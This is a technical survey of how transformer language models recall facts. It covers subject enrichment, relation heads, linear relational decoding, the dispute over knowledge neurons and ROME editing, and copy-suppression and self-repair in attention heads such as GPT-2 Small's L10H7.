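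To look for such components, they split the direct contribution of each attention head by the token it came from. For a head at the last position $i$, the part of token $t$'s logit that comes from position $j$ is, up to rescaling,

$$A_{ij}\; u_t^{\top}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

A head counted as a subject head if it took more than ten times as much of the answer's logit from the subject as from the relation, and as a relation head if the reverse held. Mixed heads drew on both. Relation heads raised the logits of many countries or many sports, regardless of which subject the prompt named. The MLPs at the last position also raised the whole set without favouring the correct answer, unlike the layer-10 MLP in GPT-2 Small.

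Subject heads respond to the subject even when the prompt is about a different attribute of it. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raised the score of "basketball" as the next word, which Chughtai and colleagues describe as a misfire. A similar head for capitals would raise the score of "Warsaw" in almost any factual prompt about Poland.

They illustrate the idea with a model that must decide whether a number is divisible by 6. It could add 1 to the score for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, add 1 more if it is divisible by 3, and give "false" a constant score of 1.5. "True" then scores 2 for the number 12 and 1 for the number 8, so the model classifies both correctly, though no part of it tests for divisibility by 6. In a language model, this kind of design does little harm to predictions, because softmax gives a wrong answer with a somewhat raised logit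 little probability if the right answer's logit is well ahead.

The account also suggests why models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". Training on the first sentence strengthens the enrichment of A and the heads that read B from it, but neither change helps the model recall A from B. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence indirect. Their dataset was small and handwritten, and they counted an answer as correct if it was among the top ten tokens. Preliminary results also suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

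### Reading an attribute with a linear map

If the subject's vector already encodes the answer, extracting it might be simple. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried to replace everything GPT-J does between the subject's vector in a middle layer and the final vector at the answer with one linear map and an offset:

$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

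Here $s$ is the subject's vector. The matrix $W$ records how much each number in the output changes in response to a small change in each number in $s$, averaged over eight examples of the relation. The factor $\beta$ is larger than 1 because $W$ alone underestimates the size of the change. They built one such map for each of 47 relations and measured how often each map gave the same first token as the full model.

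The map's answer matched the model's more than 60% of the time for almost half of the relations. The map worked much worse on the subject's starting vector, before enrichment, which supports the first of Geva and colleagues' steps. The team could also change an answer by running the map in reverse to compute what to add to the vector of Miles Davis so that the model would name the guitar instead of the trumpet. But for the relation between a company and its chief executive, none of the linear methods they tried matched the model more than 6% of the time, even though they tested only facts that the model got right.

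Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same spread in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. Agreement was 87.5% for the capital of a country and 7.5% for a person's father. They suspected that the difference depends less on the relation than on what the subject's vector already favours. To test this, they used the neutral prompt "{} is known for" to estimate which tokens a subject's vector favours in general, and checked how highly the model's answer ranked among them. Although this score does not use the relation, it had a correlation of 0.74 with the linear map's success across 28 relations.

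The map handles gender well, even though nobody is chiefly known for their gender, because there are so few possible answers. Scoring by first tokens can also make the map look more accurate than it is. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to where they studied began with "University", so a map could match the model without identifying the institution.

### Facts in the geometry of embeddings

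In the key-value account, an MLP needs more neurons as the number of facts grows. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) proved in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* that a one-layer transformer can recall facts without this growth. In their construction, a subject's starting vector has one block for each relation, which encodes the subject's attribute for that relation. A small MLP selects the block for the relation in the prompt. With $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, the vectors need only about $R \log N$ dimensions. The total number of parameters is similar because the facts are stored in the table of starting vectors instead of the MLP.

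Small models trained on random facts about 4,096 subjects also learned much the same structure. In the most informative test, a trained model was frozen and only the subjects' vectors were rewritten to encode a new set of invented facts. The frozen MLP retrieved a substantial share of the new facts without retraining, which it could not have done if it had stored the old ones as key-value pairs. When the vectors were too small to hold everything, 78 to 84% of the model's wrong answers were attributes of the right subject but for the wrong relation.

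The evidence from real language models is only correlational. Ravfogel and colleagues read attributes from the subject's vector in five models using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. The signal was weaker in the starting vectors and strongest about 50 to 80% of the way through the layers. This suggests real models have to build the structure first. Rohweder and colleagues argue that the two accounts are compatible. Early and middle layers could look up the attributes, and later layers could select from the result.

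Both theories assume that the prompt names the relation, but some prompts only imply it. In Huang, Nichani and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), a prompt pairs Einstein with Germany and Newton with England, then asks about Marie Curie. The model has to work out from memory that the pairs concern nationality, then recall hers. They proved that a one-layer transformer whose MLP already stores the facts can learn to do this from few examples, by attending equally to both members of each pair. An induction head would instead look for an earlier mention of Curie.

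### What holds in newer models

Enrichment at the subject's last token has held up best. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 CounterFact prompts each. They copied the subject's vectors from one layer into all higher layers. If the model still answered correctly, it needed no further processing at the subject. On average, this was true from about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

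Experiments have contradicted the idea that one particular layer supplies the fact. For each prompt, the team looked for a minimal set of layers that was enough for a correct answer when only those layers processed the real subject. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the layers outside the set received the activations for Bill Gates instead. The sets contained 5.9 layers on average in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the starting vector as a layer. In Llama, 33.1% of the sets skipped at least one layer between their first and last, as did 78.6% in Qwen.

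When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into higher layers, they found a second set that also worked in 80.1% of cases in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. Those sets were longer and ended much deeper in the model. This redundancy is hard to reconcile with a fact being stored in one place. But the experiments do not show how often a model relies on the second route, because they forced the model to use it. Hochman and colleagues concede that the deeper routes may be leftovers from training that play no part in a normal run.

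MLPs may not do most of the enrichment in every model. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models. Restoring early MLP outputs at the subject's last token had a larger effect than restoring early attention outputs in GPT and Llama models, but the reverse was true in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Another test conflicted with the Qwen result, because holding early attention outputs at their noisy values hardly reduced the effect of restoring the subject's vector. Choe and colleagues attributed the conflict to the method. When they set outputs to zero instead, they again found that attention contributed more.

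Even if attention is decisive there, the facts may be stored elsewhere. Hochman and colleagues describe an earlier stage of recall, in which attention gathers the tokens of a name at its last token. Removing early attention could prevent a model from combining "Angela" and "Merkel", and no later layer could then look up the right person. The knockout test would give the same result whether attention stored the facts or only combined the tokens of the name. Hochman and colleagues' data on Qwen can't be used to tell which is true, because they patched whole layers without separating attention from MLPs.

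*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) gives indirect support for the second step, in which the relation reaches the last position. Popovič and Färber recorded what each attention head added at that position just before a model wrote the second of two related names. Given these separate contributions, a linear probe trained on five examples per relation could tell five relations apart with 90 to 91% accuracy in four Llama and Qwen models, where chance is 20%. Accuracy was 75 to 87% when the probe received the sum of all heads' outputs instead. It fell to about 65% when the probe received only what the heads had read from the first name's last token, so much of the signal came from other words. Popovič and Färber caution that their analysis explains the probe's decisions, not the model's computation. A head may carry information about the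 relation that the rest of the model doesn't use.

During extraction, later positions read from the enriched subject. When Hochman and colleagues replaced the subject's vectors with another subject's from the point where enrichment was complete, the model stopped giving the right answer in more than 99% of cases. But a single late reading of the finished vector is often not enough. When all the layers above that point held the finished vector and the layers below it held another subject's vectors, Llama still failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56.1%. In those cases, the model also needed what it had read from the subject before enrichment was complete.

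## Knowledge neurons and the dispute over where facts are stored

Causal tracing and attention knockout point to layers and token positions. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) had already claimed that a fact such as Ireland's capital depends on only about four neurons, which they called knowledge neurons.

The dispute that followed concerns three claims about such a neuron. The first is that it influences the answer, meaning that changing its activation changes the answer's probability. The second is that it has one main function, meaning that a person can describe what it responds to. The third is that it stores the fact, meaning that its weights hold the link between Ireland and Dublin. The first two claims can be true when the third is false. For example, a neuron that makes city names more likely whenever a sentence asks for a capital would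 help the model answer "Dublin", but its weights would contain nothing about Ireland.

### Scoring neurons with integrated gradients

Dai and colleagues studied BERT-base, a Google model with 12 layers and 3,072 MLP neurons in each. Unlike GPT-2, BERT reads the text on both sides of a gap and fills the gap in, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___". The team scored each neuron's contribution to the right answer with a method called integrated gradients:

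$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and $P(\alpha\bar{w})$ is the probability of the right answer when the neuron is set to a fraction $\alpha$ of that activation. In effect, the method raises the neuron's activation from zero to its normal level in steps (Dai and colleagues used 20), measures how fast the answer's probability is rising at each step, and adds up the results. Measuring only at the normal level could miss an important neuron, because the probability may have levelled off by then.

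If only this neuron varies, the total is the answer's probability with the neuron at its normal level minus the probability with the neuron at zero. If zeroing a neuron lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 0.6 to 0.5, the neuron's score is 0.1. The score measures how much the neuron influences the answer's probability, whatever the reason for that influence.

Dai and colleagues knew that a high-scoring neuron might deal with syntax or with a particular word instead of the fact. They reasoned that different wordings of a fact would share the neurons for the fact but not these others. They therefore used ParaRel, a dataset with several sentence templates for each relation, and proceeded as follows:

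1. Score the neurons on every wording of the fact.
2. For each wording, keep the neurons that score at least 20% as high as the top one.
3. Keep only neurons that survive in more than 70% of the wordings. For each relation, raise or lower this threshold until facts have between two and five neurons on average.

The procedure found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact across 27,738 facts, mostly in the top layers. That number is small partly because the team tuned the procedure to make it small. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations.

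Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. These are relative changes, so a 29% fall would take a probability from 0.5 to about 0.36. Zeroing neurons chosen by how active they were, instead of by their score, lowered the probability by only 1.47%.

The neurons also responded to new text. Their average activation was 0.485 on web passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer, with the answer masked, and 0.019 on passages that mentioned only the subject. For Ireland, a sentence stating that Dublin is the capital activated the neurons far more than one recommending Dublin to tourists. But a neuron that responds to any mention of capitals would show the same difference.

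Finally, the team tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's vector from what each neuron writes to the stream and adding eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons. This shows that some of the neurons are active on the right prompts. It is weaker evidence that they held the old answer, because the edit supplies the new answer and needs only a neuron that is active on those prompts.

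### Neurons for "these" and "those"

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. They used pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses" to look for the neurons responsible for the choice between words like "those" and "that". In BERT, they found one neuron for singular words and one for plural words. The plural neuron appeared in the results for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun.

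Zeroing the plural neuron also made other plural words less likely, such as "several" and "various", although the search had not used them. But it had the same effect on "scattered", which can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Since "scattered" occurs more often with plural nouns, Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar.

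This experiment shows a weakness in the paraphrase filter, which keeps neurons for anything the prompts have in common. Niu and colleagues' prompts shared a grammatical number, so the filter kept neurons for grammatical number. Every paraphrase about Ireland's capital has a city name as its answer, so the filter could also keep neurons that promote city names in general.

Niu and colleagues also argued that the neurons influence the output too weakly to support the idea of storage, and that "the final decision still lies with the rest of the model". Zeroing the grammar neurons reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cited an evaluation by Yao and colleagues (2023), in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

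Niu and colleagues then tested ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method that Meng and colleagues built on their causal tracing results. ROME changes the second matrix of one MLP layer so that the pattern for a subject produces a new answer. Its edits worked on more than 96% of the prompts they targeted, but often failed on closely related ones. After ROME changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but when a sentence began with "Ottawa", it still called Ottawa the capital of Canada. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues concluded that MLPs store "token expression patterns", which do not amount to knowledge.

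The failure with Ottawa is weaker evidence than it seems, because models that learn "A is B" in ordinary training also often fail to infer "B is A". In this respect, an edited fact behaves like a learned one. The dentist example is stronger evidence, because the unedited model treated the two phrases alike. Some of the disagreement is also about what "knowledge" means. A link between "Canada" and "Ottawa" might be too shallow to count as knowledge and still be what the model uses to answer the question.

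### Editing a fact where tracing does not find it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the plausible inference that if changing the weights in one place changes a fact, the fact was stored there. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured how strongly causal tracing pointed to a given layer and how well ROME could replace the fact by editing that layer.

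If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, tracing results should correlate with editing success. In most layers, the correlation was close to zero, and in layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, it was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that editing methods usually target, yet edits within that range still worked.

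Hase and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured success on paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, when they used other editing methods, and in GPT-2 XL. This makes it less likely that the pattern arose only because ROME works too well for differences to appear, with an average score above 96% in every tested layer except the last. They also tried tasks that should depend more on where a fact is stored, such as erasing or strengthening it. Tracing results matched editing success best in a task designed to resemble causal tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's vectors. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation in success.

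Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that several other layers have added to the residual stream. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can control the answer, but not that the layer stored the original answer. The same applies to Dai and colleagues' edits to knowledge neurons.

Hase and colleagues still accept that causal tracing shows where a model's activations carry information about a fact, but they consider where to intervene a separate question. They also conclude that understanding a model's mechanism may not always help people change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues accept the finding about tracing but dispute this conclusion. They blame the focus on MLP weights and expect better control from methods that address the whole circuit, including attention.

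### Different neurons for different wordings

Dai and colleagues' filter discards neurons that appear for only a few wordings of a fact, so its results do not show how many there were. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, counted them. They found the neurons for each wording separately and calculated a consistency score for each fact:

$$CS = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for more than one wording}}{\text{number of neurons found for any wording}}$$

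If the wordings of a fact yield ten different neurons and only two appear more than once, the score is 0.2. The team used three methods to find neurons and classed a fact as inconsistent if its score fell below a fixed threshold. Under all three methods, 77% of facts were inconsistent in Llama 3 8B, 55% in Llama 2 7B and 42% in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the threshold, but overlap was low even among the facts that passed it. In Llama 3 8B, the average score of those facts was between 0.16 and 0.19, depending on the method.

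The team confirmed that the difference matters by erasing neurons in Llama 3 8B. When they erased the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact, the effect barely carried over to other wordings, scoring 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.30 for consistent facts. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings of an inconsistent fact raised the score to 0.40 but damaged the model. Its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose by 105%.

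Chen and colleagues propose that neurons belong to a particular wording of a question rather than to the fact, and that attention selects which of them become active. When they weakened the strongest attention scores, activation fell in the neurons for the current wording but hardly changed in those for other wordings. They present the proposal as a repair of the knowledge-neuron idea. When they chose neurons that scored highly and consistently across wordings, erasing an inconsistent fact carried over to other wordings at 0.30, and perplexity rose by only 9%.

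The three ways of finding neurons are all versions of integrated gradients, so they could share errors. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) describes both integrated gradients and causal tracing as often imprecise. Measurement error may therefore explain some of the disagreement between wordings. Chen and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting a neuron as shared even if it appeared for only two wordings. Measurement error alone also would not explain why the effect of erasing neurons carried over so much better for consistent facts.

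### The same neurons for unrelated facts

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) found that unrelated facts led to the same neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. Balogh ran integrated gradients on 20 factual prompts, with answers ranging from Paris to Jupiter, and listed the top 20 neurons for each. Eight neurons each appeared in 16 to 19 of the lists. If these neurons stored particular facts, they should have appeared in fewer lists.

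On average, each list included 7.3 of the 27 neurons that Balogh had already identified as having general roles, such as making common words like "the" more likely. The number expected by chance is 0.18. Balogh notes that this comparison overstates the effect, because integrated gradients selects influential neurons and these 27 are influential by nature.

Balogh then set the top 20 neurons for each prompt to zero. The probability of the right answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average, whereas it should have fallen if these neurons stored the fact. It rose for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell by 2.1 points for one. Balogh's explanation is that these neurons push the prediction towards common words, so removing them makes an answer already present in the residual stream more likely. On this view, the neurons influence the prediction but don't store the fact. In a smaller test,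 Balogh copied the activations of the top neurons from one country's prompt into another's. None of five attempts transferred the capital.

The size of the rise is puzzling because, by Dai and colleagues' formula, zeroing a single neuron with a positive score should make the answer less likely. The neurons may have different effects when removed together, or the top 20 may have included some with large negative scores. Balogh removed all 20 at once, so the result does not show which explanation is right.

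The evidence is narrow, since it comes from 20 prompts and one layer of a model with 124 million parameters. The last layer is also an unusual place to look for facts, because Lv and colleagues had found that in GPT-2 Small it weakens an answer that earlier layers have promoted. Balogh found no similar group of neurons in the other 11 layers, and accepts Geva and colleagues' finding that MLPs in the middle layers promote correct attributes. Dai and colleagues studied BERT instead, drawing neurons from all its layers and keeping only those that passed the paraphrase filter. Balogh leaves open whether those neurons store facts.

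Balogh concludes that facts reach the last layer through attention. Attention could pass on what earlier MLPs supplied or draw on its own weights, so this does not determine where the facts come from. In their survey *The AI Hippocampus*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) still list storage in MLPs and storage in attention as the two main hypotheses, and describe newer work that looks for circuits spanning both. Huang and colleagues also note that attention layers may encode some facts.

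### Neurons with one main job

The idea of a knowledge neuron also faced a more general objection. Many researchers came to believe that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. If so, a neuron that influences the answer "Dublin" might also respond to things that have nothing to do with Ireland or capitals. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are trained to represent a model's activations using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

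Some researchers have returned to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and they used this to trace circuits directly through neurons.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a bolder argument in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In extracts that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

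Cammarata argues that many neurons look mixed only because they have branched out from one idea to related ones. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain that sequence. In an image model, a neuron that seemed to combine cats' faces with the fronts of cars turned out to detect V shapes.

Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports how many neurons can be interpreted in GPT-2 XL, the model in which Meng and colleagues traced facts. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of its 307,200 neurons. Using modern AI tools, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. Mowshowitz warns that the 1.7% and a 90% figure for Qwen are not directly comparable.

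Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata uses too loose a definition of a single meaning. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to Nanda. Nanda also doubts that knowing what individual neurons do guarantees a complete understanding, because their effects may depend on which other neurons are active.

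That concern applies to facts. If a model produces answers by adding up partial contributions, as Chughtai and colleagues proposed, a neuron might have one clear function, which is to raise the scores of many Polish cities. Zeroing it could make "Warsaw" less likely, so integrated gradients might identify it as a knowledge neuron, even though it would not store the fact that Warsaw is Poland's capital.

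## Suppressing a likely answer

Researchers tracing circuits repeatedly found attention heads that worked against the right answer. In the sentence about Mary and John, two heads in GPT-2 Small, L10H7 and L11H10, attend to Mary, the correct completion, and lower its logit. (L10H7 means head 7 in layer 10, with both numbers counted from 0.) Olsson and colleagues had noticed heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token, as induction heads do, but then lower the logit of the token that followed it. When Lv and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small names a country's capital, they found L10H7 and L11H10 again, apparently working against the answer.

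When Chhabra and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small further on such sentences, for up to 100 passes through the data, the negative heads grew stronger along with the name mover heads. Training should remove a head that only does harm, so this result suggests that the negative heads do something useful that a narrow set of prompts does not reveal.

### Copy suppression in three steps

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined what L10H7 does across ordinary text. They define a negative head as one that mainly reduces the model's confidence in particular tokens, and they call the main job of L10H7 copy suppression. In "All's fair in love and", it works as follows:

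1. Earlier layers predict that the next word is "love", which is already in the prompt.
2. At "and", L10H7 attends to the earlier "love", because the residual stream at "and" now favours that word.
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

The probability of "war" then rises, although the head does not promote "war" itself. L10H7 searches the prompt for the token the model is about to produce, rather than for the current token as an induction head does.

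To see how typical this is, the team replaced the head's output with its average on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and recorded where predictions got worse. Half of the head's benefit came from the 5% of predictions it affected most. In 80% of a sample of these, a token from the prompt met three conditions: it was among the model's ten most likely predictions just before the head, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. For instance, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the head lowered the logit of "Adobe", and the text continued with "passwords".

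This explains the puzzling results on narrow tasks. The head makes "love", which would be wrong, and "Mary", which is right, less likely because in both cases earlier layers favor repeating the word. This doesn't require information about which completion is correct.

### Evidence from the weights

The second and third steps make predictions about the head's weights, which one can check without running the model on any text. Let $\tilde{e}_v$ be the vector for token $v$ after the first MLP layer, which in GPT-2 Small represents a token better than its starting vector does. If the head attends only to $v$, the change in the logit of any token $t$ is, up to rescaling,

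$$\Delta z_t = u_t^{\top}\, W_{OV}\, \tilde{e}_v$$

If a head suppresses the tokens it attends to, this number should be most negative when $t$ and $v$ are the same token. For 84.70% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, the token's own logit was among the ten that the head lowered most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". McDougall and colleagues point out that one "the" does not make another more likely, so copying it in earlier layers would not improve predictions.

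Real text gave similar results. When the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24% of cases. Sometimes it suppressed another token even more, usually a variant of the same word, such as "prison" after "prisons". McDougall's team therefore suspect that the head suppresses close variants of a word as well as the exact token.

For the second step, they calculated how strongly a prediction of $t$ draws the head's attention to $v$:

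$$s_{tv} = u_t^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, \tilde{e}_v$$

Here the unembedding vector $u_t$ stands in for a residual stream that predicts $t$. For 95.72% of tokens, the token itself got the highest score. The match was much weaker when the team used the vector of a current token instead of a predicted one, which suggests that the head wasn't just matching identical words, as duplicate-token heads do. That explanation was possible because GPT-2 Small uses the same table to read tokens in and to turn the final vector into predictions.

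Both calculations assume that the stream holds only one token. On real prompts, the direction of the predicted token accounted for only part of the head's attention, and McDougall and colleagues could not say what the rest of the stream represents.

### How much of the head this explains

The team then tried to delete everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, as measured with the logit lens. From each of those outputs, they kept only the part that lowered the token's own logit. They replaced the rest with averages.

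They compared the resulting predictions with the normal ones using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, which is zero when the two are identical. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is

$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}}$$

where $\overline{D}_{\text{kept}}$ is the average divergence when only copy suppression survives, and $\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}$ is the average when the head's whole direct contribution is replaced by its mean. The result was 76.9%. In the 1% of predictions that depended most on the head, it was 88.1%.

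The figure depends on the measure. KL divergence gives little weight to changes in tokens that were already unlikely. When the team used prediction error instead, the test preserved 82% of the head's net benefit. Counting improvements and deteriorations alike, it preserved only 45% of the head's effect. Many other late heads also scored above 50% on parts of the test, although L10H7 scored highest.

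The test also does not show how strongly the head will act in a given sentence, because it keeps the head's own attention weights for the tokens that pass the filter without explaining where those weights come from. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention using only the directions of the predicted tokens, the share fell to 25%, or 61% after adjustments that allowed for related words. The head improved predictions on average, but it made them worse almost as often as it made them better.

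### Why models learn to suppress

McDougall and colleagues offer three possible reasons why such heads form. First, they may reduce overconfidence. A model that is already almost certain gains little by becoming more certain if it is right, and loses a lot if it is wrong. Removing the direct effect of L10H7 turned GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. Second, the heads may form to correct early layers that copy too readily, in which case the effect on confidence could be a by-product. Third, they may counteract a tendency to repeat the current token in models that use one table for input and output tokens. This cannot fully explain the heads, because the team also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate tables.

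If negative heads form to correct copying, they should appear in training after copying begins. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found this order in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They tracked which of the two names the models chose in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Early in training, all three models preferred John, the repeated name, for a period. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the smallest model chose correctly only 31.7% of the time, while its predictions of ordinary text were steadily improving.

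At that point, a set of heads was already copying the repeated name. Replacing their outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name shifted the model towards "Mary". When Dahiya and Blondin changed the name that these heads read at its first mention, the heads promoted the new name instead. The head that later lowered "John" the most put less than 1% of its attention on the second "John" at this stage, but 85% a thousand training steps later. Putting this head's fully trained weights into the early model closed 35 to 68% of the gap between the early and final logit differences, depending on the model.

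The order fits the second theory, although Dahiya and Blondin do not claim to know what causes it. Suppression may become useful only once there is copying to correct, or the training data may favour this order. Dahiya and Blondin picked the suppressing heads for their effect on this one task, so they may not do what L10H7 does in ordinary text.

Suppression helps the Pythia models because the head makes the wrong name less likely, whereas L10H7 in GPT-2 Small makes the right name less likely. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on which word the rest of the model would have copied.

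### Self-repair

Copy suppression also explains some of the self-repair that complicates ablation experiments. If a head that copies "Mary" is ablated, L10H7 has less to suppress, so it subtracts less from Mary's logit. This offsets part of the drop in the logit, although no component takes over the ablated head's work.

McDougall and colleagues measured this by ablating the three name mover heads in GPT-2 Small. For each later head $c$, they compared its direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, $x_c$, with its contribution afterwards, $y_c$. Its share of the repair is

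$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum covers all the later heads. L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39%. Backup name mover heads contributed in a different way. They normally attend less to a name that the name movers are already copying. Once the name movers are gone, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it themselves.

Ablation therefore understates the importance of the name movers. Negative heads are also easy to overlook, because a search for components that make the right answer more likely leaves them out of the circuit.

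Ablating a negative head has the same problem. L10H7 weakens the residual stream's prediction of a word, so L11H10, in the next layer, suppresses that word less. When L10H7 is ablated, L11H10 suppresses the word more, which hides part of L10H7's effect.

The 39% figure was measured with three heads ablated, on one task, in GPT-2 Small, so it provides little evidence about the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues measured in a much larger model. Even in GPT-2 Small, researchers only partly understand what triggers repair. When McDougall and colleagues removed the direction of the name's unembedding vector from the name movers' output, most backup heads hardly changed, so these heads must be responding to something else in that output.

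### Suppression in newer models

The detailed account of copy suppression covers GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Medium, the same attention test identified two of the three heads that most suppressed the right name. The broadest evidence for larger and newer models comes from *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024), which infers the functions of heads directly from the weights of six models, including Llama-3.1 70B.

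They listed word pairs for 20 relations, such as a country and its capital or a word and its synonym. For each head, they calculated which tokens it would raise and lower most if it attended to the first word of a pair. They counted a head as implementing a relation if the second word was among the most raised tokens for at least 15% of pairs, and as implementing the suppressive version if the second word was among the most lowered. Of the heads they could classify, 20 to 36% had at least one suppressive function, depending on the model.

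These functions are broader than copy suppression. The list of relations includes plain copying, so a head that lowers whatever it attends to would count, but so would a head that attends to "Poland" and lowers "Warsaw" when "Warsaw" appears nowhere in the prompt. The method also covers only what a head writes, not when it attends to a given word. Elhelo and Geva have causal evidence for heads that promote a relation, since removing the heads for capitals cut Pythia 12B's accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0%. They report no matching test for the suppressive functions, so it remains uncertain how often these affect a newer model's answers.

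A whole layer can also partly cancel the output of the layer before it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), these vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Vectors from layers further apart did not. Scaling up one layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, so the second layer was reacting to the first. The second layer cancelled some directions in the first layer's output almost completely and strengthened others.

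Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. In the number 1,808,202, for example, a layer might produce features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the final token, and the next layer might use the context to remove two. They did not test this idea, and nobody has shown what the cancelled content means. This cancellation is separate from copy suppression, since it is absent from GPT-2, where L10H7 performs copy suppression. It also differs from self-repair, which appears after an ablation, because it happens on almost every token in an ordinary run.

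### Damping in the last layer

A model can also lower the probability of an answer that isn't in the prompt. Lv and colleagues observed, for example, that when GPT-2 Small completes "the capital of France is", the last layer makes "Paris" less likely. The country-specific part of the two negative heads' output accounts for little of this drop. When the team replaced it with an average, "Paris" became only slightly more likely. The heads had mainly been lowering the probability of "France", as copy suppression would predict, since "France" is in the prompt and "Paris" is not.

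Lv and colleagues attribute most of the fall in "Paris" to two other processes in the last layer. First, most of its attention heads attend to the first token of the prompt, and some of them then write vectors that favour very common tokens, such as "and", "a" and the full stop. Second, the MLP moves the stream towards an average over the vocabulary,

$$\bar{u} = \sum_v f_v\, u_v$$

where $f_v$ is how often token $v$ occurs in the training text. To show this, they used the regression that had isolated the step from "France" to "Paris", and looked at the remainder $b$ in the last MLP layer. In GPT-2 Medium, the relevant part of $b$ pointed almost exactly from the answer towards the average (a cosine similarity of 0.976). The match was looser in GPT-2 Large (0.661). In GPT-2 Small, $b$ resembled the average itself but did not point clearly away from the answer.

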